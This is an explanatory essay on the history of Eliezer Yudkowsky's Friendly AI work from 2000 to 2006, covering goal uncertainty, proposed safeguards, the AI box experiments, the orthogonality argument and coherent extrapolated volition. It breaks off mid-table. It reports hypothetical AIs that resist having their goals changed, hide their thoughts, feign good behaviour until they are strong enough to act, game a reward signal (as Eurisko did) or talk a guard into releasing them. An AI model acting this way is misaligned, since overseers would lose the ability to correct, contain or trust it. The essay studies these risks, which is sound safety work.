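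Meanwhile, the AI's thoughts would progress from templates with a few blanks to combinations as free as sentences, and its deliberation from one planned thought to sequences of them. He guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe once it could produce such sequences, even with fill-in-the-blank thoughts and hand-made symbols. After reaching general intelligence, the AI would come to understand its own design and rewrite itself in machine code. From then on the work would look more like teaching than programming, until the AI's skills reached human level and the Singularity followed.

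A *hard takeoff* would begin when the AI could keep improving without much human help and would not stop until it was well past human intelligence. Yudkowsky thought this would probably happen after the AI began to think in a humanlike way but well before it matched human intelligence, though he could not rule out an earlier start. He believed he knew a set of abilities sufficient for a takeoff, but he did not know which of them were necessary, so he could not call an AI safe just because it lacked one.

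The structure of Friendliness therefore had to be complete before the AI rewrote itself in machine code or became creative about its own design, and all of the safety work should be finished before a takeoff.

### Goals as guesses

*Creating Friendly AI* is a book-length description of that structure. Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, and the nanotechnology advocate Eric Drexler also praised it. Yudkowsky assumed the worst for engineering purposes, as a bridge builder plans for ten times the expected traffic. He planned for an AI that might go from its first self-improvements to superintelligence in weeks or hours, control advanced nanotechnology and hide its thoughts. He also allowed for fundamental philosophical errors by its programmers. He could not rely on any list of correct rules under those conditions, so he wanted an AI that would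 find and fix its makers' mistakes.

Yudkowsky's working idea of Friendliness was that the AI should prevent pain, death and other changes that people do not want, and try to grant their requests. In the extreme case, which he called the Sysop Scenario, a superintelligence would act as an operating system for all matter in human space, and harming someone without permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics.

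Friendliness would be the AI's only final goal, or *supergoal*, and everything else would have value only as a means to it. The AI would want to become more intelligent, for instance, because a more intelligent Friendly AI could do people more good. Yudkowsky warned programmers against giving a means a value of its own. If they gave an AI the final goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unsolved problem in mathematics, it might turn the solar system into computers and exterminate humanity along the way. The programmers would have given it the task without their reason for it, which was to have a proof that somebody could read.

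A final goal creates a difficulty because the AI has a motive to defend it. Suppose an AI has three final goals and its programmers decide to delete the third. If it lets them, its future self will pursue only the first two. Judged by its current goals, it should therefore stop them, even if the third goal was a typing error.

Yudkowsky's answer was to make the final goal uncertain. The AI would treat its current idea of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, just as a traveller knows that a map can be wrong about the road. What the programmers type would be evidence about that thing. He called this *external reference semantics* and worked through an example using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The AI starts out 90% sure that some action, X, is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds and counts how often the programmers would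 say each thing:

| What the programmers say | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unfriendly | Chance that X is Friendly, after hearing this |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One sentence from the programmers thus takes the AI from 90% confidence that X is Friendly to almost none. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made up numbers like these, and the result depends heavily on the smallest, the nine worlds, which means that the AI expects its programmers to condemn a Friendly action once in 10,000 times. If it expected that once in 100 times, their objection would leave it about 91% sure that X was unfriendly. If it expected that once in 10 times, it would be only 50% sure, and the programmers could no longer count on it to stop.

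The AI's trust in its programmers also begins with the programmers telling it that they are trustworthy. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular but argued that it did no harm as long as the programmers were in fact reliable, since the AI could check many of their statements. He concluded that they must never exaggerate. If one in five of the claims they called 99% certain turned out false, the AI would learn to read "99%" as 80%. A deliberate lie would be worse, because an AI that caught one would have reason to doubt everything else its programmers had told it, including its purpose.

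The uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. If the AI shut out its programmers, it would lose its best way of raising that chance.

Yudkowsky illustrated the point with four imaginary conversations. In each, a programmer tells the AI to love its mommy and daddy, the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, and the programmer protests. The first AI has fixed goals and ignores the protest, since changing its goals would mean fewer copies. The second aims at the programmer's satisfaction and offers to rewire the programmer's brain until it is satisfied. The third treats the protest as better evidence about its goals and agrees to change, but it has already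 converted the Midwest. Only the fourth asks first, because it has learned that it can be wrong about its goals and that a ten-second delay does little harm.

### Errors in the programmers themselves

An AI that only learns from its programmers will learn their errors too, so Yudkowsky wanted it to look at why they hold their views. He used the term *shapers* for the deeper principles, such as a dislike of circular arguments, that lead a person to one moral belief over another. Programmers could also mark a value as an *anchor*, meaning that they were sure of it but not of all the reasons for it. If their stated reason turned out to be false, the AI would look for a better one before giving up the value.

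The most ambitious part, *causal validity semantics*, applied the same idea to the AI's own code. If you are typing "friendly" and a stray "q" lands after the "r", you delete it because you did not intend it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat a bad line of code, a bad goal system, or even a mistake in his whole theory of Friendliness the same way. It would work out what its makers had been trying to do and rewrite itself as they should have written it.

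The AI would eventually set aside whatever was peculiar to its programmers and rely on what nearly all humans share. Yudkowsky expected selfish wishes to cancel out, because each person's favour someone different, and altruistic ones to add up like light waves in a laser. His example was two children with one candy bar, where one wants all of it and the other wants to split it equally. A compromise would give the greedy child three-quarters, but the fair split is still half each.

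### Why no laws and no cage

This design ruled out Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and any other rule that programmers might simply install. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would come to see its code as a record of what somebody once typed. Programming it to crave ice cream, for example, would work in the long run only if typing "you ought to crave ice cream" to the AI would also work. If the AI saw no good reason for the craving in the message, it would see none in the code.

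Yudkowsky considered the case of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules. It once produced a rule that gained a nearly perfect score by listing itself as a discoverer of other rules' good ideas. Lenat eventually protected a small part of the code from the program. Yudkowsky thought this kind of protection was enough for the early stages of any AI, but not for an AI that understood its own design. He also objected to thinking in terms of "controlling" the AI, joking that anybody who started to do so would lose their Friendship programmer's licence.

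In March and July 2002, Yudkowsky also ran two "AI box" experiments to test whether a human guard could keep an AI confined. He played the AI in a typed conversation and tried to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper to release it. Both gatekeepers let him out. Two volunteers are a tiny sample, but confining a superintelligence would require guards who never give in.

Yudkowsky still wanted safeguards, provided that a Friendly AI would agree to them. It would have reason to, he argued, because it could see that young AIs are untested and that a later version of itself might go wrong. He asked for these in particular:

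- **Openness.** The AI should never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. Hiding might be right in some rare case, for example if the programmers were about to damage it by mistake. But an AI that *thinks* it has found such a case has more probably malfunctioned, so it should decide in advance not to act on that thought.
- **A flight recorder.** A log of every input, on tamper-proof storage, would let people reconstruct the AI's mind at any past moment. A rogue AI would then have to deceive every tool that anyone might later invent, as well as today's. A full check would take as much computing as the AI had used in its whole life, which the institute could not afford. In the cheaper version, the AI would help build a system that wrote its thoughts out in readable form before it could act to conceal them.
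- **Wisdom tournaments.** The AI would imagine itself with missing knowledge, false moral advice or even an urge to kill, and work out how it could still have made the right decision. Yudkowsky saw that a simulated hostile AI is itself a hostile AI. He suggested an imagined copy whose every thought the real AI could read, guarded by two layers of protection, and said that one failure of the first layer should be enough to give up the method.

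He also ruled out creating AIs through artificial evolution because selection keeps only traits that improve test results. A program evolved to win at chess would lose any concern for people unless that concern helped it win.

The institute also published recommendations for other AI projects, the "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI", a day before the finished text came out. Yudkowsky advised companies that believed their work might one day surpass human intelligence to build each part of the Friendliness structure one step before they needed it. They could include only the tenth of the moral content that provides nine-tenths of the benefit. To help these companies, he hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist", who would be kept apart from the institute's own AI work so that they could sign nondisclosure agreements.

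### What he took on trust

The plan depended on the AI's initial desire to be Friendly, because the AI would use that desire to guide every later correction. Yudkowsky said that an AI with this core could repair any number of surface errors, and that it needed some correct content to find the right answer. But he had no way to write the core in code or mathematics. An AI that started with a slightly different core would correct itself just as thoroughly towards the wrong goal.

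He saw part of this danger. He warned that uncertain goals, unless defined very carefully, would come to stand for whatever signal adjusts them. The AI might then care about the words "You have been Friendly" appearing on its keyboard input instead of about being Friendly. His remedy was for the AI to understand that the words refer to something beyond themselves. He diagrammed what this would look like but did not show how to program it.

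Yudkowsky was guessing that human morality would converge. He wrote that he had concluded in April 2001, two months before publication, that a Friendly AI could handle any moral problem a human could, and he called this conclusion "still very tentative". He expected it to be more reliable after a year or two, when people were building research versions, but nobody at the institute built one.

Yudkowsky also assumed there would be warning signs before serious trouble. He expected to see a hundred innocent mistakes before one that damaged the AI's Friendliness, and several dozen obvious disasters of that kind before one that escaped notice. He offered no data for this, and he described an exception, an error that occurs when the AI is clever enough to hide it but not yet clever enough to find and fix it. His reassurance works best for a weak AI that improves slowly, but his engineering assumptions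 were about one that might improve in hours.

### A reason to build carefully

The institute treated safety as a feature of the AI it meant to build and did not see it as a reason to stop. The purpose stated on its tax forms was a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Yudkowsky wrote that the future of humanity was at stake and that the harm from failure could be arbitrarily large, and he concluded that the remedy was better design. In the table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI*, the policy chapter has minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment, Bill Joy's word for giving up a line of research, and a plus sign beside "selective support."

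Yudkowsky thought Lenat had taken a real, though tiny, risk in switching on Eurisko, since nobody had ever run such a system and no part of it would have guided a takeoff. He found it disturbing that, as far as he knew, nobody had treated Eurisko as a risk at all. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had at least calculated whether their bomb might ignite the atmosphere before they went on to test it.

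His standard for when to launch allowed some delay. If an AI was not plainly safe, he weighed the safety gained from another day of work against the risk that the world would destroy itself in the meantime, through nanotechnology, biological warfare or somebody else's unfriendly AI. If that outside risk were 5% a year, another year of work would be worthwhile only if it lowered the AI's own risk by more than about five percentage points. Somebody who expected a nanowar within the decade would therefore not wait long. The comparison left out the option of never launching.

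Yudkowsky told McCullagh that he saw a good chance of the government interfering and spoiling the Singularity. He said he was taking these actions because they offered the best available chance of success, not necessarily because he thought success was likely. Although he thought blind evolution could not be made safe, he wrote that if grey goo were already consuming the Earth, people might as well run evolution on a computer built with nanotechnology and hope that it produced a Friendly mind.

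## How Yudkowsky came to think his own plan was deadly, 2000–2003

Yudkowsky began to work on Friendly AI out of concern for fairness. In 2000 he still accepted his 1997 argument that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was. He therefore thought nobody could have a legitimate reason to quarrel over the Singularity, because a superintelligence would discover what was right and do it. Then, as he recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), it occurred to him that some people might want an AI to do particular things, such as not kill them, even if life had no meaning.

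Yudkowsky's premises implied that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, including respecting people's wishes. But people would still have a reason to oppose his project and back one that respected their wishes, and that conflict could hinder his project even if life did have a meaning. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would probably prefer not to die whether or not life had a meaning. Yudkowsky lived by the rule that he should not be embarrassed if his thoughts were broadcast to the whole world, so he could not take Atkins's money and keep quiet about the problem.

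He therefore set out to design what he called a fallback morality, which an AI would follow if pure logic gave it no motives. He thought of this as patching a small hole in a nearly perfect theory. But designing it made him ask for the first time how a programmer would put a morality into a machine, a job he had left to the superintelligence.

On 19 April 2001, the day after he released the draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky revised *The Singularitarian Principles*. He wrote that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and added in brackets "probably true". He marked as "unknown" whether such ethics would look like kindness or love. He still allowed that superintelligences might break people up for spare atoms and be right to do it, in which case people clever enough to follow the reasoning would agree and commit suicide. If there was no objective morality,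 he would choose the paradise he hoped for. He saw Friendly AI as insurance in case his main theory was false.

Yudkowsky later called his thinking in 2001 a rearguard action against the truth. The fallback let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then a 20% chance, without admitting the whole mistake. He gave up the open-source project but still wanted to move fast and start coding as soon as the money came in. He no longer assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, but he kept repeating his old arguments against restricting technology. He now thinks these small admissions let him keep repairing the old plan, when admitting the whole mistake at once would have forced him to rethink everything.

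Yudkowsky's mistake was keeping the same plan as he raised his probability that a superintelligence would have no morality of its own. Raising it in steps was a normal way to respond to evidence, but even a 10% chance was a good reason to stop hurrying.

### Intelligence as steering

In 2002, after Yudkowsky put the draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" online, a reader named Emil Gilliam remarked that his design for an AI looked much like his account of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would probably be too hard for human engineers to build because they would not understand it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he compared this reasoning to believing that a flying machine needs feathers.

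He says he broke the habit by accident, while writing a science-fiction story he never finished. It featured a device that forces a chosen outcome through a physical effect that reaches back in time. If the device guarantees a parcel will arrive on Friday, a courier must collect it on Thursday, so somebody must pack it on Wednesday. The device causes all this without thinking or wanting anything.

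Until then he had seen only a contrast between human intelligence, which looks ahead, and natural selection, which does not. The device gave him a third case, and he asked what all three had in common. He concluded that each narrows the future to a small part of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an *optimisation process*.

The new definition mattered because the usual one, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, had let him keep picturing a person. It makes no sense to expect a device that only makes parcels arrive to judge between its goals or realise that its programmers had meant something else, though it seems natural to expect this of a wise mind. He began to picture a mind as an engine with two parts, a model that predicts the results of each action and a *utility function* that gives every outcome a score. The engine takes the action with the best predicted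 score. If the programmers put in a different function, the same engine steers toward different outcomes, and nothing in it checks whether the function is a good one.

He then looked again at the goal system he had designed in 1997 and decided that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. This is probably because an AI that assumes something is worth doing, but does not yet know what, will keep collecting whatever would help with any goal unless it finds the right one.

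One reader, who had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms, commented that he could not see the big deal. The comment is fair, since someone who starts from equations has no reason to expect an AI to be kind. Yudkowsky had started by thinking about clever people, so the point was less obvious to him.

### The verdict

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that he gave up the old plan in late 2002. He thought it would be self-flattering to say "I almost destroyed the world!", and he had already heard another would-be AI builder say nearly the same thing with some relish. But he also thought that pointing out he had never had any code to run would excuse him too easily, since he had meant to build and run an AI that he now believed would have been deadly.

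Yudkowsky thought his deepest error was emotional. He had always worn a seat belt and knew that he could die, but he had believed that the future was indestructible. He granted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but assumed that if people survived until the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even while designing Friendly AI, he did not really believe that he could fail. He now saw that he was "not being graded on a curve", so even the most careful project in the world could kill everyone.

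He also stopped treating ignorance as an excuse. When other AI builders told him they did not know that their approach couldn't work, he compared them to someone who asks how you can be sure he won't win the lottery. He argued that if you do not know whether a piece of ground hides a landmine, a clever reason for stepping on it will not help you.

In practice this meant saying "I'm not ready to write code", which was awkward for the head researcher of a charity that had been asking for money to write it. Yudkowsky wrote that AI researchers respect people with running code and give some credit to those who only need funding, but have no category for someone who intends to build an AGI and is still working out what he doesn't know. He admitted that this loss of status was part of why he took so long.

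One reader asked how much such gross failures had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current thinking. The reader also found it odd that someone so open about his mistakes still wrote as though he had never admitted one.

### The argument, premise by premise

The four essays tell a story, but they also contain an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Goals do not follow from intelligence. A mind can be extremely capable and aim at almost anything.
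2. Goals that would be good for people are a small target among all the possible ones.
3. A powerful system with the wrong goals will not repair them.
4. Therefore nobody should build such a system before knowing how to give it good goals.

The claim that goals and intelligence are independent is now usually called the orthogonality thesis. Thinking harder often makes people behave better, which seems to count against the thesis. Yudkowsky accepted this about humans and explained it by evolution in a post of 12 December 2002, replying to Bill Hibbard, a Wisconsin researcher who had written a book about superintelligent machines. Our ancestors argued about one another's motives, Yudkowsky wrote, and so developed both real altruism and a talent for finding noble reasons for selfish acts. A person who becomes intelligent enough to see through the excuses is left with the altruism. An AI with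 no such ancestors has no hidden altruism for its intelligence to uncover, so programmers would have to put it there deliberately.

Two years later, Yudkowsky traced his mistake partly to relatives who had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with goodness. He had spent so long arguing that the two are connected, which he still thought true of people, that he applied the idea to machines.

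A commenter called Roko objected that many minds, including Roko's own, do not maximise a utility function. Roko gave the example of a universe with only two states, A and B, and a program that switches between them forever. No scoring of A and B explains this behaviour, because a program that scored A higher would stay in A. Another commenter replied that the program could be maximising a function that gives 1 to histories in which A and B alternate and 0 to all others. Roko answered that by that standard everything is trivially a maximiser.

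Roko's objections do not count against the premise, which requires only that a capable mind with terrible goals is possible. He was right that a theory that fits all behaviour predicts very little about which AIs people will build. Yudkowsky said that he did not think of humans as maximisers either, and that "the insight is the insight."

The claim that bad goals are likely needs separate support. Yudkowsky's best example again came from arguing with Hibbard, who proposed training AIs to value human happiness, as shown in people's faces, voices and body language. On 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky replied that drugging people would satisfy this AI, and so would making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Worse, the AI would appear to work for as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose if it tried.

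Hibbard thought this absurd. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's answer that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human, so tiny pictures of smiley faces would not fool it. That is probably true, but an AI that knows a mannequin is not a person could still make mannequins if its training taught it to value the expression and not the person behind it.

A stronger objection is that people may be able to hit even a small target. Most arrangements of metal can't fly, but engineers design aircraft that usually do. Engineers learned this from crashes, however, and the mannequin AI would pass every test until it was strong enough for the failure to be final. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had expected to see a hundred innocent mistakes before a serious one. By May 2003 he was describing a mistake that gives no warning. The premise depends on that description,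 because if weak AIs do show the faults that strong ones would have, builders can improve their aim.

*Creating Friendly AI* had already argued that an AI has a motive to defend its final goals, even mistaken ones. In the post of 12 December 2002, Yudkowsky applied this to an AI that learns by reinforcement, meaning that events in the world strengthen or weaken its goals. He argued that as soon as such an AI could modify itself, it would delete the mechanism that alters its goals. It thus "flash-freezes itself", and mistakes in its goals can no longer be repaired.

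Roko accepted that a perfect maximiser would protect its utility function, but saw no evidence that other minds would modify themselves into perfect maximisers. Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, worried about "goal drift", in which an AI accidentally changes its goals through many small revisions to its code. Both points weaken the claim that an AI's goals would stay fixed, but they offer little reassurance, because a goal that drifts at random is unlikely to end up in the small set of goals that are safe for humans.

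The more serious exception came from Yudkowsky himself. He told Hibbard that freezing feels wrong to humans because they treat moral arguments as evidence about something outside themselves, and he had designed his Friendly AI to do the same. An AI that wants correction would accept it, so the premise applies only to systems whose builders failed to give them that desire. In December 2002, Yudkowsky still thought his design showed how to do this.

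Someone can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion about what builders should do, if a less careful team will build AGI anyway. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made this argument in a reply to the 2008 essay. Another commenter answered that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner, and that beating a rival matters only if you have something better to offer.

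In 2003 Yudkowsky did not conclude from this that governments should stop anyone from building AI. Hibbard wanted an agency to monitor AI projects, because he expected that companies and governments would otherwise build AIs to serve their own profit and power. Yudkowsky replied on 10 May that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "The problem is people doing it by accident." He said people who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because anyone who learned to give an AI chosen values could as easily choose fair ones. He thought it was hopeless to force Friendly AI on a builder who opposed it.

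### What it did to the case for speed

*The Plan to Singularity* had given every Singularity the same value. Once good and bad ones have different values, the same formula can lead to the opposite conclusion. In an invented example, a team that rushes has a 50% chance of reaching superintelligence first, and a careful team has a 40% chance. A good superintelligence counts as 1 and every other result as 0.

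| Assumption | Rush | Take care | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every superintelligence is good | 50% | 40% | Rush |
| 10% of rushed ones and 50% of careful ones are good | 50% × 10% = 5% | 40% × 50% = 20% | Take care |
| 40% of rushed ones and 50% of careful ones are good | 50% × 40% = 20% | 40% × 50% = 20% | Neither |

In the first row, only being first matters. In the second, the careful team is four times as likely to bring about a good result, and it would still do as well as the rushed team if caution cut its chance of being first to 10%. Rushing is better only if a rushed AI is more than four-fifths as likely to be good as a careful one.

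The table gives all other futures a value of zero, so it ignores what happens when somebody else wins. Suppose a careless rival wins whenever the team does not, and the rival's AI is good one time in ten. Rushing then leads to a good result 10% of the time, and taking care leads to one 26% of the time. Legg's worry is therefore a reason to do the careful work quickly, but on these figures it does not justify rushing.

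Yudkowsky says he should have followed a stricter rule than the formula: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." In the second row, the careful team also builds a bad superintelligence 20% of the time. Under the formula, it should go ahead if the only alternative is to rush, but under Yudkowsky's rule it should not. A reader pointed out that the best available choice can still kill you, and that all anyone can do is improve the odds.

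The strict rule makes most sense if people can survive the wait, and Yudkowsky did not think they could wait for long. In a December 2004 post he wrote that somebody had to build a Friendly AI before somebody else hacked together a self-improving one, and that the second was easier. He still believed in a race, but now against other people's AI instead of nanotechnology. He answered anyone who defended a plan as better than its rivals with "Being the best counts for absolutely nothing; you have to be adequate". That is a good reason not to launch a bad AI, but it leaves open what a careful team should do when a careless one is about to finish.

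### What he wrote at the time

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky warns that he is unsure of the order and years of the events, and that people who were there have already corrected him once. His mailing-list posts are a useful check on his account.

On 23 June 2002 Yudkowsky was still confident in his design. When a subscriber to SL4 asked what knowledge he lacked to build the structure of Friendliness, he answered, "Anything like that which I know about is already fixed." He tentatively called the theory "structurally inescapable" because he could imagine no failure that the AI would not itself recognise as a mistake. He said he had thought so since inventing its central part in 2000, which fits the recollection that the fallback design began that year. He wanted readers to reach the conclusion "I now know how to build a Friendly AI."

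He illustrated the design with an imaginary conversation in which a programmer teaches an AI called Aileen how to interpret horror in an AI's builders. It usually means that they left something out. But selfish builders might also be horrified if their AI turned out altruistic and would not make them kings of the world. The programmer suggests asking whether the builders would change their minds if they were more intelligent.

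Aileen then points out that if its foundations were faulty, it would think it was right whatever rule it had learned about horrified programmers. The programmer first answers that any statement might be wrong, which helps only a little. The second answer satisfies Aileen: somebody can probably repair the damage if it wrongly goes along with the programmers, but nobody can if it wrongly defies them. Aileen works out for itself that programmers who try to win its agreement by contradicting their earlier advice are probably the ones in the wrong.

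The dialogue is ingenious, but it begins with an AI that already understands words like "mistake" and argues in good faith, and building that AI is most of the problem. Less than eleven months later, Hibbard complained that the institute's recommendations depended on undefined words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken". "Yes, I know," Yudkowsky replied on 10 May 2003, and he called the book "confessedly incomplete". A working theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things in the world, the information reaching the AI's senses, and computations it knew how to perform. He agreed that not having one was alarming. The institute had published guidelines for other people's projects two years earlier, but he said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researcher understood enough to have written them from scratch.

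His thinking therefore changed a great deal between June 2002 and May 2003, and late 2002 falls in the middle of that period. But his posts from December 2002 do not suggest that his faith in technology had just collapsed. On 9 December he wrote that he would like to see research into raising human intelligence, and offered his ideas to anyone with at least a hundred million dollars a year. He added that humanity was not paying enough attention for that, and that "Moore's Law goes on ticking". Three days later he was still referring Hibbard to his 2001 and 2002 designs, and he criticised Hibbard's proposal as too defensive because "you have to step forward as far as you can". His call for programmers in April 2003 does not suggest a collapse either.

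Yudkowsky may have concluded that his plan was deadly in the last weeks of 2002, or kept the conclusion to himself for a while. It seems at least as likely that he later remembered a change of several months as a single moment. The argument about frozen goals, a main part of the later case, appears in the same December post as the advice to step forward, so he may have had the ideas before his mood changed.

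Yudkowsky's later language appears gradually in the posts that follow. On 29 May 2003, he wrote that politicians lacked the humility "in the face of Nature" to survive the Singularity. Five years later, he built his confession around Nature being allowed to kill him. *HUMOR* (Yudkowsky, 2003), posted to SL4 that October, contains a joke table for a role-playing game, in which players who badly fail at building a Friendly AI roll dice to see what goes wrong. By May 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" was a more accurate name for the AI he wanted. In December 2004, he mentioned in passing that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He also said he used to call superintelligence unpredictable, back when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him.

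Those last two remarks rule out 2005 as the date of the change of mind. Wikipedia's article on MIRI gives that year for the institute's turn to managing risks, and the institute also moved to the Bay Area then. MIRI's range of 2000–2003 is safe because it covers everything from the first doubt to the public admission that the design was unfinished. One commenter on the 2008 essays thought that most of this had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said, and remembered intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. That memory helps date only the fallback design, whose date nobody disputes. The idea of an optimisation process came after the "Levels" draft, so no earlier than April 2002.

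Yudkowsky decided that his 1997 goal system would have killed everyone, "to the extent it was coherent enough to be talked about". He called the 2001 design incomplete but did not say it would have killed everyone.

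## Safety first, then building, 2003–2010

Yudkowsky still meant to build a superintelligence after deciding that his old plan was deadly. In his 2004 essay on the AI's goals, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he imagined the institute raising the money, finding the people, solving the technical problems and starting a superintelligence before anyone else threw together an AI that could do nothing but improve itself. He now wanted to solve safety before anyone wrote the AI's code, and he thought the hardest part of safety was still unsolved.

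He split Friendly AI into three problems. One was to keep a goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself, which he considered relatively straightforward in theory. Another was to choose something nice for the AI to do. The hard one was to find any way of specifying a goal that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity by default. For example, an AI built to value presses of a reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward.

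He thought it was much easier to build an AI that would wipe out humanity than a Friendly AI (FAI), because a programmer could try things until something began to improve itself, and faster computers would make that easier every year. He wrote that more computing power "helps not at all on FAI". In 2000, his fallback plan if nanotechnology came first had been to run a crude seed AI on the very fast computers it would provide.

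The cryptographer Wei Dai was already arguing in 2004 that the institute should put more resources into warning people about unsafe AI. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025) argues that a small team working fast and in secret could not trust its own checks. Cryptographers have published security proofs that experts everywhere examined, and people have still broken the systems years later because the proofs rested on wrong assumptions. Dai thinks it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell far short of working. Another participant in the discussion replied that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to, a team whose solution had survived thorough scrutiny might be right to go first.

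### What humanity would want

*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) was Yudkowsky's answer to the question of what the AI should do. He introduced it with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B, and Yudkowsky called that hypothetical choice Fred's *volition*.

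Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. The AI would act where those wishes agreed.

The clause about the people we wish we were matters most. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others. An AI that could examine Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. In that case, killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The clause about growing up together requires the AI to predict how people would change one another's minds, since nobody forms their values alone.

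Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust such a prediction:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the person's wishes are.
- **Muddle** is how far they contradict one another.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as they are now.

If spread and muddle were too great, the AI was to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down. It would also need much stronger agreement to do something than to prevent it. If our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could follow, the AI should not push people to eat it but probably should stop them from destroying it. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

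He soon decided that these rules about agreement might not belong in the first version, because a rule that requires compromise is very hard to remove by compromise. He meant CEV as a starting procedure that could give way to another AI, a constitution or nothing at all, depending on humanity's extrapolated wishes.

This meant Yudkowsky did not have to write down his own morality. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were clever enough to build a superintelligence and sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He would advise them not to trust their present selves and to consult the whole world, and he thought he had to take the same advice. If all builders followed it, they would have less to fight over.

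The most serious objection to CEV is that the majority might want something terrible. Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20% of people care about fairness. The rest might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent conscious beings inside it and torture them, and he admitted that "this is a real possibility". He refused to rule it out with a list of rights, because then the programmers would be deciding for humanity, and he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He thought most people probably do wish to be better, but he called his grounds for this "worthless reasoning".

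He did allow for a *Last Judge*, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." But a judge from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have switched the AI off over interracial marriage. If the judge said no, the programmers could try again, using up to about three starting points in total. Picking one of three possible futures gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the outcome, while picking one of sixteen would give them 4 bits.

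A libertarian correspondent asked why the AI should not follow each person's own volition. Yudkowsky replied that a collective procedure could later hand decisions to individuals, but an individual procedure could never change the rules by which individuals affect each other. He also worried that an AI serving only a baby's own volition might turn the baby into something other than a human adult, because a six-month-old's mind may contain nothing that specifies growing into one.

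Yudkowsky had only a partial answer to the worry that predicting people in enough detail might create conscious copies of them, and suggested asking again in a year. He also warned that the CEV proposal described what he wanted and not how to do it, and that he might scrap the idea in 2005. He feared that people would enjoy arguing about it too much, so he charged members of his mailing list SL4 for speculating about what CEV would decide, at rates from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

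### The argument of the risk chapter

Two years later, Yudkowsky (2006) made a more conventional case for worrying about AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted for an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes that appeared in 2008. When he announced the draft, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect links from his 2001 book to it.

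Yudkowsky argued that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. In his view, a builder who doesn't know how to make an AI friendly does no harm if he recognizes his ignorance. Yudkowsky blamed much of the false confidence on the habit of imagining other minds as human. Old science-fiction magazines, for instance, showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, as if the insects would find women attractive. He argued that human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds.

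He then described two ways well-meaning builders could fail. In a *philosophical failure*, they choose the wrong goal. For example, programmers who believe that communism makes people happy might build an AI to impose communism. If they are mistaken, the AI would continue anyway, because they made communism its goal instead of happiness.

A *technical failure* comes from code that does not do what its author thinks. Yudkowsky's example was a story, possibly untrue, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers took 200 photographs, half of them with tanks, and trained the network on 100. It sorted the other 100 perfectly, but the Army then found that the network did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky thought the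 AI Hibbard had proposed, trained to value happy faces, could fail in the same way.

His argument for a sudden jump used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added material layer by layer at a steady pace, but what mattered was the number of new fissions that each fission caused. Yudkowsky proposed that self-improvement might work in the same way:

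| Further improvements caused by each improvement, on average | What follows from one improvement |
|---|---|
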